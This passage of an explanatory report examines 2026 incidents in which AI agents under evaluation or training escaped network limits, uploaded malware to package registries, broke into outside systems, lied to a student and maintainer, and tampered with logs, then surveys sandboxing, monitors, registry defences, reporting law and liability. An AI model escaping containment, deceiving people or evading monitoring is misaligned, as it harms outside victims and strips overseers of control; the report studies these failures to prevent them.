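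OpenAI chose a related design for training, in which models search and browse only a large collection of web pages that the company has stored and indexed. Removing every web task would have made training too unlike the models' later work, which requires them to find information and use websites. Stored pages work well for reading, but they can't respond as a live service would when a model creates an account or uploads a file.

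Better simulations could also strengthen a model's habit of assuming that everything is simulated. A laboratory that replaces real websites with copies should therefore train its models to respect boundaries inside simulations.

The case for letting a test agent publish on a live registry is weak. A simulated registry can measure most of the same skill, and the main difference is that it doesn't endanger people outside the test.

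### What the organisations have changed

| Organisation | Internet access | Checks before a run | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None by default, with exceptions agreed case by case | Sandbox, solvability and written scope | Blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person |
| AISI | Only with a specific justification, under detailed network controls | Task correctly specified and solvable by the intended route | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
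| OpenAI | Offline environments with stored web pages | AI agents try to break the containment | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet |
| Irregular | New access protocols, with shared standards still to come | Setup agreed with customers and fictional names rechecked | Better log monitoring and more manual review |

Anthropic has the most specific rules for writing prompts, and OpenAI has gone furthest in removing live access. AISI had already used detailed network controls in every evaluation except its cyber ranges. Irregular's promises are harder to assess because it left much of the detail to a planned white paper.

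Anthropic still permits internet access for some outside tests of unreleased models. It first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope. This condition seems sensible, although Anthropic doesn't say how reliable they must be.

### Evidence that the changes work

OpenAI's first round of changes wasn't enough. In August, it introduced stricter isolation and paused some training for two weeks, as described in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. But on 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days late that month. On 23 October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting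 off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It built the monitors after the incidents to catch that behaviour, so they should do well on those transcripts, and a new kind of attack would be a harder test. In a review of its recent internal evaluations, which is a little more informative, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in to an outside system.

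Outside evidence is still limited. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were beginning independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

A few months without an incident wouldn't prove much either. If incidents occurred in 1 in 10,000 simulations, the upper limit Irregular gives, a developer would still have about a 61 per cent chance of completing 5,000 runs without one. The developer would need about 30,000 consecutive runs without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. Deliberate attempts to break the protections, like OpenAI's, can reveal weaknesses much sooner.

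### Users and models outside these rules

Anthropic's rules apply to organisations that run cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. Some partners have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for other work, such as finding flaws in their own software. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing separate rules for these partners. Defensive work often involves real systems, so they can't always use a sealed sandbox. They may need to rely more on a written scope, live monitoring and human approval.

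Rules for cyber evaluations also wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agents that flooded RubyGems while looking for council agendas. OpenAI's broader monitoring might cover such agents. It now applies to most uses of the company's models and every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, but much of that monitoring happens after the fact, too late to stop an upload.

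Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap in prevention. Developers can train these models to respect boundaries and test them before release, but afterward they can't require a sandbox, monitor what an agent does or stop it mid-task. Users can also retrain a model to undo this training. For agents built on these models, the platform that receives the upload may be the first protection that doesn't depend on the user.

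## What can platforms and their users do once the code is posted?

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but by then 15 machines had run the code. Faster removal helps. Registries can also make it harder to open accounts and upload packages, and users can refuse to install anything newly published. Many of these measures were responses to attackers who hijack trusted packages, so they work less well against an agent that publishes a new package from its own new account.

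### Checks on accounts and uploads

PyPI requires a verified email address, uses captchas to deter bots and limits how quickly users can do certain things, according to its *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024). Since the start of 2024, it has also required two-factor login for publishing. This stops a thief who has stolen only a password, but not an agent that registers its own account, because the agent holds both factors.

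PyPI has also tried blocking entire email providers. It banned inbox.ru after a spam campaign used over 250 new accounts to publish more than 1,500 projects, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). An earlier ban on Outlook addresses lasted more than two years and kept out honest newcomers as well as bots. PyPI now checks the reputation of each address and rejects disposable ones, so Outlook users can register again.

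The newer check might not have stopped Mythos 5, which eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Anthropic hasn't named the provider, so outsiders can't tell whether PyPI would refuse it today. Phone verification worked better, because the model never managed to get a phone number.

Upload limits work best against floods of packages. They would have done almost nothing against Mythos 5, which uploaded three versions of one package. Even against a flood, a limit per account isn't enough, because the uploads can be spread across many accounts. The inbox.ru campaign averaged only six projects per account, and OpenAI's agents also opened many accounts on RubyGems. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend, counts thousands of accounts and tens of thousands of packages, far more than other sources do. Even if Mend's count is much too high, a registry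 needs to limit new accounts as well as uploads.

SecurityWeek reported at the time that RubyGems planned to keep registration closed until it had tighter limits on account creation and a firewall for its website. During a spam wave in 2018, PyPI's operators had built switches to quickly block new accounts and new projects, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Spam on PyPI* (2018). Such a switch gives staff time to clean up, but it also blocks honest newcomers while it is on.

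### Scanning, quarantine and removal

PyPI generally publishes packages before checking them for malware. Outside security researchers scan new uploads and report suspicious ones through a faster channel than ordinary users have. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and these reports can trigger an automatic quarantine, which stops people from installing the project while administrators examine it.

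Before PyPI introduced quarantine, its administrators' main tool was deleting the whole project. PyPI (2024) describes deletion as "pretty much irrevocable", so a mistake could seriously harm an honest maintainer. Administrators can reverse a quarantine, which lets them act on weaker evidence. PyPI also includes the quarantine status in the data it serves to installers and mirrors. This could help with malicious copies that survive on mirrors, but only if the mirrors' software acts on it.

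PyPI has the best published figures on removal times. It received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66 per cent within four hours and 92 per cent within 24, according to the *Python Developer Tooling Handbook*. At least 160 reports therefore took more than a day. If these times start when someone reports a package, they leave out the time before anyone noticed it. PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

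Automatic quarantine isn't always faster. According to PyPI's report on the litellm and telnyx attacks, the automatic system quarantined telnyx 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, while litellm took 1 hour 12 minutes. The system presumably had to wait for enough trusted reports. During the ChainDrop outbreak, npm took about 100 minutes to restore a safe version of keyv.

RubyGems now checks a package's contents when someone uploads it. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) explains that RubyGems is also using AI to look for vulnerabilities in its most critical packages. This search may prevent future hijacks, but it isn't designed to find a malicious package from an unknown author.

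Platforms also need to protect the machines that process uploads. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone with a publishing key put a hostile search pattern in a package's metadata. In a local test, RubyGems' maintainers combined the flaw with a second bug to run their own code on the part of the system that handles uploads. They fixed it in November and found no sign of an attack in 29,100 recently published packages, but their logs didn't go back far enough to rule out earlier attempts.

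### Publishing from a verified build system

A maintainer who publishes with an ordinary key has to store it somewhere, and malware may find it. The old RubyGems keys that OpenAI's agents tried to steal were especially dangerous. RubyGems (2026) explains that each one carried every permission for all of its owner's packages and never expired.

Trusted publishing avoids storing such a key. The maintainer tells the registry which build system may publish the package, such as a particular automated job on GitHub. When the job runs, the registry verifies its identity and issues a credential that soon expires. Users can also get a signed record of where a release came from, which helps them notice one that didn't come from the usual build system.

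The litellm attack began with a stolen publishing token, so trusted publishing might well have prevented it. Both litellm and telnyx adopted it afterwards. Registries are also making stored tokens less useful to thieves. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm has begun to phase out the most sensitive uses of tokens that bypass two-factor login.

An attacker who controls the build system can still publish with a genuine credential, as the Ultralytics attacker did through the project's own workflow. PyPI therefore recommends that a person approve each release before the build system can publish it.

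None of this would have stopped Mythos 5, which could have created a GitHub project, connected it to its PyPI account and published the same malware with a valid record of origin. The record would show which project the package came from, but not whether the project's owner was honest.

The record does help anyone who wants to inspect the code. Tournoij (2026) points out in *Dependencies should be fetched directly from VCS* that a Ruby package can contain anything, whatever its public source code looks like, so a careful programmer might read harmless code on GitHub and install something else. Tournoij prefers the Go language's system, which fetches the source directly and has no separate step for publishing a package.

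### Why a seven-day wait works

Suppose an agent posts brackwater-tools to PyPI at 9:00. At 9:20, a new programmer at Brackwater Freight follows the setup guide. With ordinary settings, the programmer's laptop installs the package and may run its code. PyPI doesn't remove the package until 9:50.

With a seven-day waiting period, the installer rejects the package because it is only 20 minutes old. The package has no older version to install instead, so the command fails. The installer could not accept the package until 9:00 the following Monday, almost a week after PyPI removed it. In the earlier formula, this user adds to the number of installs only if the exposure window is longer than seven days.

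Many installers added a waiting period for new releases in 2026, but most leave it off by default. Stephane Robert's blog reports that npm added one in February without turning it on. pnpm, another JavaScript installer, has made everyone wait 24 hours since April. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, introduced an optional wait in June, and *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (Shibata, 2026) announced the same option for Ruby's basic install command in November. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's installer will get one too.

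GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing updates to a project's packages, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). It does not delay security updates, because users stay vulnerable while they wait for a repair.

Users need to be able to override the wait for the same reason. If every available version is too new, Bundler stops, shows how many versions it excluded and suggests the option that turns off the wait. This is convenient for a person installing an urgent repair. But a coding agent told to get a project working might simply follow the suggestion, so companies may want to require a person's approval before the wait is turned off.

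A waiting period would have protected ordinary programmers from Mythos 5's package, but apparently only security vendors' scanners installed it. Waiting also wouldn't have prevented the abuse of RubyDoc, which ran a package's code when someone requested its documentation, even if nobody had installed the package.

### If everyone waits

Waiting to install new packages works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. If everyone waited seven days and nobody scanned new packages, the same attack would happen a week later.

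Detection can depend heavily on people who install new releases without waiting. In the litellm attack, the malicious versions drew about 780 downloads a minute, and the first report came after 79 minutes, or roughly 62,000 downloads. If 90 per cent of those users had been waiting, and it had still taken 62,000 downloads to produce a report, the first report would have come after about 13 hours, well within a three-day wait.

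If 99 per cent had been waiting, exposing the attack would have taken about five and a half days. Users with a seven-day wait would still have been safe, provided PyPI acted promptly, but those with a three-day wait would have installed the malware. In this example, waiting only changes who makes the early downloads that expose the attack, not how many are needed.

Scanners make detection much less dependent on victims. Aikido's software detected the hijacked chalk and debug packages within five minutes, so almost every user could have waited to install them without delaying their detection. The remaining danger is malware that behaves normally until the usual waiting period has passed. Longer waits give researchers more time to find it, but also delay ordinary bug fixes.

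A registry or mirror can also delay new packages for its users. gem.coop, a package server created by former RubyGems maintainers, is testing a version of its mirror that hides new packages for 48 hours. This protects people who never change their installer's settings, as long as they use that server.

### Pinned versions and install scripts

Waiting mostly matters when a project chooses a new version. A project can also keep a lock file, which records the exact versions it uses and a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The installer then rejects any file whose contents have changed. PyPI's guidance warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't a lock file, because it contains no fingerprints.

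Until July 2026, an attacker who had taken over a PyPI project could add a malicious file to a release that was years old. A user who had pinned only the version number might then have installed it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule that closed this gap, which PyPI believes nobody had exploited. The change affected few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

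Neither measure helps with a package that a project has never used. Brackwater's new programmers have no trusted version of brackwater-tools to pin, so a waiting period would protect them better.

Users can also stop packages from running code during installation. When npm 12 blocks a package's script, the user can approve the package, and npm saves that decision with the project so that it applies to colleagues too. npm 12 also blocks packages that come directly from a Git repository unless the user allows them, because such a package could replace the Git program and run code even with scripts turned off (GitHub, 2026).

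In Python, users can get similar protection by accepting only wheels, which installers unpack without running. McKerchar writes that Mythos 5's code ran when a machine installed the package, so this setting would probably have prevented the code from running at that point. But the code could still have run later if someone had used the package, and Mythos 5 might have changed its method if the first version had failed.

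### Machines with nothing to steal

The vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered would have benefited most from keeping valid credentials off the scanner, as StepSecurity does.

Programmers can install unfamiliar packages in a container that has no access to their passwords. RubyGems 4.1 can also move a user's publishing key from a plain text file into the operating system's protected store, where malware that only searches files would miss it. The user has to turn this feature on.

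A container doesn't help much if the attacker only wants its internet connection. RubyDoc built documentation inside a container, but Adlam points out in *RubyGems May Attack* that it could reach the network. OpenAI's agents didn't need to escape the container to fetch council agendas.

Edwards recommends that companies block uploads to RubyGems from build systems that have no reason to publish. RubyDoc's servers read packages and produce documentation, so blocking their uploads would have cut off the agents' simplest way of getting their results back. Blocking uploads from a company's build system would also stop the company's own agent from publishing a package from it. Malware scanners are harder to restrict, because a scanner with no network connection might miss malware that downloads its harmful part later.

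### When a pull request looks convincing

Maintainers decide whether code is released at all, so they can't rely on waiting periods to judge a contribution. In the myNetwork case, a working bug fix, a passing automated test and a second user's approval were not evidence that the code was safe.

The maintainer's best defence is to look at what the whole change does and give little weight to what people say about it. A bug fix that also downloads a program needs an explanation. Maintainers can ask the contributor to remove everything unrelated to the fix, or write their own small fix from the bug description. They can also run the change in a container that holds no credentials, as Demir did.

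A comment from an unknown account shouldn't count as an independent review. Even a long history of contributions is limited evidence that an account can be trusted. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to a widely used compression program, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor. An agent might be able to maintain many such identities at once.

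AI reviewers can help, as when Claude supported Demir's suspicion of the myNetwork code. But a reviewing agent reads text written by the attacker, which may contain hidden instructions, so it should not be able to merge changes or access publishing keys. PyPI similarly advises maintainers to avoid automated jobs that run outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions, the weakness that hackerbot-claw exploited.

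All this takes time. A volunteer who tests 20 contributions a week, at 15 minutes each, loses five hours. Some maintainers will reasonably stop accepting code from strangers, and their projects will lose help from honest contributors.

### Should platforms host exploit code?

GitHub's current rule grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when the platform removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a fix, but attackers were breaking into many servers that still lacked it. Microsoft owns GitHub, and critics accused the company of suppressing research into its own product. GitHub asked for comments on new rules in April and adopted them in June.

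GitHub's current policy still allows exploits posted for research, but if attackers are widely abusing one in a campaign that relies on GitHub, the company may restrict access to the copy it hosts. It usually does so by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the code only as a last resort.

Defenders use public exploits to test their systems, check that a fix works and write software that detects attacks. Attackers can use the same code to break into systems that don't have the fix yet. GitHub can't share the code only with defenders, since anyone can open an account.

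Whether publishing an exploit prevents more attacks than it causes depends partly on how quickly attackers could write their own. In the earlier example of 10,000 vulnerable servers, publishing one on the first day added about 750 attacks if attackers would otherwise have needed two weeks. To cancel out those attacks, the public exploit would have to make owners install the fix four times as fast. If attackers needed only one day, owners would have to install it only 10 per cent faster.

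As AI makes exploits quicker to write, keeping them off GitHub becomes less useful, at least against attackers who can use AI well, though it remains more useful against less skilled ones. A short delay before publication is a reasonable compromise when most owners of affected systems haven't had time to install a fix.

GitHub's rule clearly prohibits the malware in the myNetwork pull request. The rule is harder to apply to attack tools like those OpenAI's agent left in public repositories, because a researcher might post similar files for study. Moderators who see only the files can't easily tell whether someone is using them in a live attack.

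### The cost of identity checks

A registry could require a phone number or an official identity document from every publisher. A phone check might well have stopped Mythos 5, but a criminal can buy or borrow a number, and so could an agent with money. Identity checks on new accounts also don't stop a thief from taking over an existing one.

Much of the burden of identity checks would fall on honest volunteers. Some have no suitable phone or identity document, and others write privacy tools under a false name because their government might punish them. A registry that collects identity documents also has to protect them from hackers and may be legally required to hand them over. The Python Software Foundation received three subpoenas for PyPI users' data in March and April 2023, according to PyPI.

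Registries could instead delay a new account's packages without asking who owns the account. Scanners would get each package immediately, and everyone else a day later. An anonymous volunteer would have to wait a day, whereas an identity check might keep that person out permanently. PyPI would have removed Mythos 5's package before ordinary users could install it.

The delay would have to cover more than the first upload. The publishers of ambar-src posted hundreds of harmless versions, then added malware three days later, and an agent could do the same. A registry could delay every release from an account's first month and have staff quickly exempt urgent security fixes. PyPI would need more than one full-time safety employee to handle those exceptions reliably.

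## Who must report such an incident, and who is answerable for the harm?

A registry can remove a malicious package without knowing who wrote it, but the organisations that Claude models broke into depended on Anthropic to tell them about the break-ins, because a company can't cancel a stolen password until it learns of the theft. No general rule required Anthropic to tell them, and nobody has settled who should pay for the damage.

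### How the victims found out

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July 2026, four days after it began its review and three days after it found the incidents. The victims had been exposed for longer. Hakan, who identifies the PyPI package as mlflow-ui, found registry records dating it to 18 July, nine days before the notice. The records also show that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes.

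Other victims waited longer. The earliest incident in the July report dates from April. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, so it could not have notified that victim for at least six months. Anthropic said in September that it had notified all affected parties.

AISI was quicker because its own security team noticed the attack on myNetwork while the agents were still running. AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI published its account a week later.

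When the researchers published their report in September, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible for the May flood, according to Kitts and colleagues. Willison thinks either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to contact the registry. OpenAI may also have searched the wrong logs. Anthropic's first review covered only cyber evaluations, and a similar review at OpenAI would have missed agents that were looking for council agendas.

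Forlini reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. In one June case, which didn't involve publishing code, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The law firm Lowenstein points out that in both the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the company that caused the incident held most of the evidence. Its claim that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves is too strong for Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in and had contacted the FBI, but it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

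### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both put the duty to report on the developer of a frontier model, which they define as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act puts a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Would the PyPI case qualify? |
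|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case | Almost certainly not |
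| RAISE Act (New York) | Largely the same events, after amendments | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Almost certainly not, and the law wasn't yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful |

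California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mythos 5's package injured nobody, and the known damage was the theft of one vendor's credentials and a break-in to its database.

California's rule on deception applies even if no one is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to evade oversight in the PyPI case. In the GitHub case, the model lied persistently, but to a student and a maintainer, and the rule covers only deception of the developer. The rule fits the Hugging Face agents better, because they tried to fool the scoring program and tamper with logs. OpenAI could still dispute whether their conduct showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

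The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader and covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The PyPI upload would arguably have met that test. The governor's amendments replaced this definition with one close to California's. Anthropic could have met the 72-hour deadline, since it contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents.

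In Europe, it's unclear whether a break-in to a live database counts as "serious harm to property". A court might decide that it does, but Anthropic hasn't said what the database held or what the intrusion cost. Opus 4.7's attack is more likely to be reportable because the model downloaded users' email addresses, which could bring in data protection law. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic says in its July report that it told Irregular, PyPI and the affected organisations, but doesn't mention any regulator.

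A test of an unreleased model may fall outside the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Irregular's exercise was supposed to be a simulation, so Anthropic could argue that it never chose to test in the real world. That argument would be much weaker if Mythos 5 was already on the European market on the day of the upload. SB 53 has no general exemption for unreleased models, but its rule on deception excludes evaluations designed to provoke it.

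None of these duties applies to AISI or Irregular, because neither developed the models.

Data protection law doesn't fill the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to tell its regulator, but the company that caused the breach has no equivalent duty to tell the victim. If one of Anthropic's victims was subject to that law, its 72 hours would have started when Anthropic called.

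These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, so a near miss may never be reported to a regulator. On 18 July the genuine mlflow package had 778,243 downloads, according to Hakan. If 1 per cent of those downloads had been of the fake package instead, it would have been downloaded about 7,800 times. PyPI's quick response largely prevented that, but by limiting the damage it also made the incident look less serious under these laws.

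### Intention and negligence

If a human employee had uploaded the package and used the stolen credentials, a prosecutor would ask what the employee intended and knew. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessness about damaging a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly requires intentional access without authorisation, or the knowing transmission of code that intentionally causes damage.

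A prosecution over the PyPI upload looks unlikely to succeed. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack, but a model can't be a defendant. Anthropic's staff can be prosecuted, but they learned of the package only after PyPI had removed it. Although courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, they have no settled rule for attributing what a model wrote to the company that runs it.

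A negligence claim doesn't require intention. The victim has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes judge precautions with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

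In Anthropic's July review, the probability of a break-in (P) was about 1 in 23,500 per run. An automatic check for internet access costing, say, 10 cents per run would have been worthwhile if the average break-in cost its victim more than $2,350. A few days of a security team's time would easily cost more than that. But nobody knew the probability beforehand, and a court should judge defendants on what they could reasonably have foreseen.

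AISI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. According to its technical report, AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and AISI had deliberately left its agents connected to the internet.

Even a clearly careless defendant might not have to pay. Courts in England and the United States often refuse compensation for lost time or money when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. RubyGems' staff spent hours cleaning up, and Demir spent part of a summer arguing with an AI, but it would be difficult for them to recover those losses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some civil claims, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

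Under a new EU product liability directive, people harmed by defective software don't need to prove fault to claim compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies can't claim under it, so it wouldn't help a security vendor.

### Developer, evaluation partner, government tester and user

Anthropic, the developer, is the most obvious defendant in the PyPI case. It trained the model, ran it without the usual safeguards and wrote the false statement about internet access. It couldn't escape liability in a Californian court by arguing that the model acted autonomously, because a state law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else contributed to it. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes to its processes "as if the responsibility were ours alone",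 but a court wouldn't necessarily read that as an admission of legal fault.

Irregular built the exercise with the open connection. Because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in Irregular's exercises, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Irregular said in a statement quoted by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* that such discoveries show why rigorous testing is necessary. That is a good reason to run tests, but it doesn't excuse running an unsafe one. The models also behaved differently in similar conditions, so the faulty setup isn't solely to blame.

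The contract between Anthropic and Irregular may determine how they divide the cost, but it can't stop an outsider from suing either of them. The outsider's carelessness may reduce the award. If the security vendor lost $100,000 and a court found it 30 per cent responsible for the loss because it had left a working password in its scanner, the vendor would recover $70,000.

AISI ran the test in the GitHub case and chose the model's internet access and prompts. People can sue the UK government for its employees' negligence under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, but they would have difficulty proving a loss, since AISI knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic bears less responsibility than in the PyPI case because it didn't run the test, though it trained a model that would lie to strangers.

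OpenAI trained and ran the agents that flooded RubyGems. No evaluation partner appears in the public accounts, so responsibility is easiest to assign in this case, yet RubyGems waited about four months for an explanation.

Users who give an agent a task may also be answerable for the harm it causes. Whoever directed hackerbot-claw to attack GitHub projects acted with criminal intent, and using an agent is no defence. By contrast, the user whose OpenClaw agent reportedly published malicious npm packages told it to stop. That user might still have been careless to give the agent publishing credentials, but blaming the user alone would ignore the role of whoever designed an agent that kept going.

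Lowenstein advises companies to ask whether their contracts with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that reach their systems. This advice is useful for customers, but the PyPI package could reach companies with no connection to Anthropic or Irregular, and a company can't negotiate a contract with every developer whose agent might upload something.

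### Official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be expensive and could change how it designs its models.

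The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power is better suited to deciding whether the companies misled customers about safety than to addressing the PyPI upload, whose known victims were security vendors rather than Anthropic's customers. The commission could find that a company's safety claims were honest without deciding whether the company owed the vendors anything.

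Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". The reporting laws in California and New York take a different approach, under which a breach with minor effects would be unlikely to count as a reportable incident. Information Age reports that the Australian government is planning stricter AI rules.

### METR as an outside investigator

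METR's investigation of the Claude incidents is the main independent check on Anthropic's account. Anthropic announced the agreement for the investigation on 9 September. If the initial eight weeks began that day, they ended on 4 November, but the work may have started later, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December.

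METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In limited time, it found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator who reads only the company's transcripts could therefore be misled, so records held by PyPI or GitHub are a valuable cross-check.

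The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic have improved, but they still give Anthropic a lot of control. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments.

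METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) isn't about the incidents, but it came out under the newer terms. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If Anthropic redacted the incident investigation in the same way, readers would learn METR's conclusions but couldn't check much of the reasoning.

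Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Most importantly, METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

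Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR's work still has some value, because METR itself disclosed the social ties and the redactions, and its findings at OpenAI were unflattering. But an invited investigator can examine only the companies that invite it. In the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a plane crash.

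### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Compulsory disclosure is most justified when it notifies victims. A company whose password an agent has stolen needs to know quickly, even if the damage is less than a billion dollars. When developers or testers discover that an agent has entered an outsider's systems or run code on them, a law could require them to notify that outsider within 72 hours if they can identify it. A short confidential report to a regulator could follow.

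Early reports are often wrong, which is one objection to requiring them. In its July report, Anthropic overstated what it knew about the models' beliefs, and it later corrected its figure for how long the package was online. But the law could require a brief notice first and a full account later, since a victim can cancel a password before anyone explains the model's behaviour.

A more serious objection is that a deadline starting at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic had to search its old transcripts to find its incidents, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. The law would therefore also have to require developers to keep logs and review them, since, as Lowenstein points out, logs are of little use if no one queries them.

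Companies may also fear that an honest report will become evidence against them. US aviation law bars the use of the safety board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, but victims can still prove their case with other evidence. Lawmakers could adopt the same rule for AI incidents, though victims would then have little chance of winning without access to the developer's logs.

### Shared incident databases

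OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases, and Anthropic found three within three days. This is good evidence that companies learn from one another's failures. A shared database could also show sooner that several incidents involve the same supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each had a model attack an outsider during Irregular's tests, but none of them could have seen this pattern from its own records alone.

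Public databases depend on what companies choose to reveal. The AI Incident Database dates the PyPI case to 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement, because Anthropic hadn't given the real date. If Hakan's records are right, the incident happened 12 days earlier. The entry also lists PyPI among the AI systems involved, although PyPI is a package registry. It links to 16 reports, but many are news stories based on the same announcement, so the number mostly reflects press interest.

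A confidential database run by a regulator could hold exact dates, victims' names and technical details. The objection is that it would attract hackers, and that outsiders couldn't check it. Publishing a version without the victims' names would help outsiders check the database, but some victims would be easy to recognise from the details.

### The argument for slowing down

Anthropic wants a coordinated slowdown in AI development so that safety and security research can keep up. Its own records support the argument. Anthropic admitted in August that it was creating training environments "faster than our systems could vet them" in spring 2026, and it suspects flaws in those environments contributed to the incidents. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests it had let those areas fall behind.

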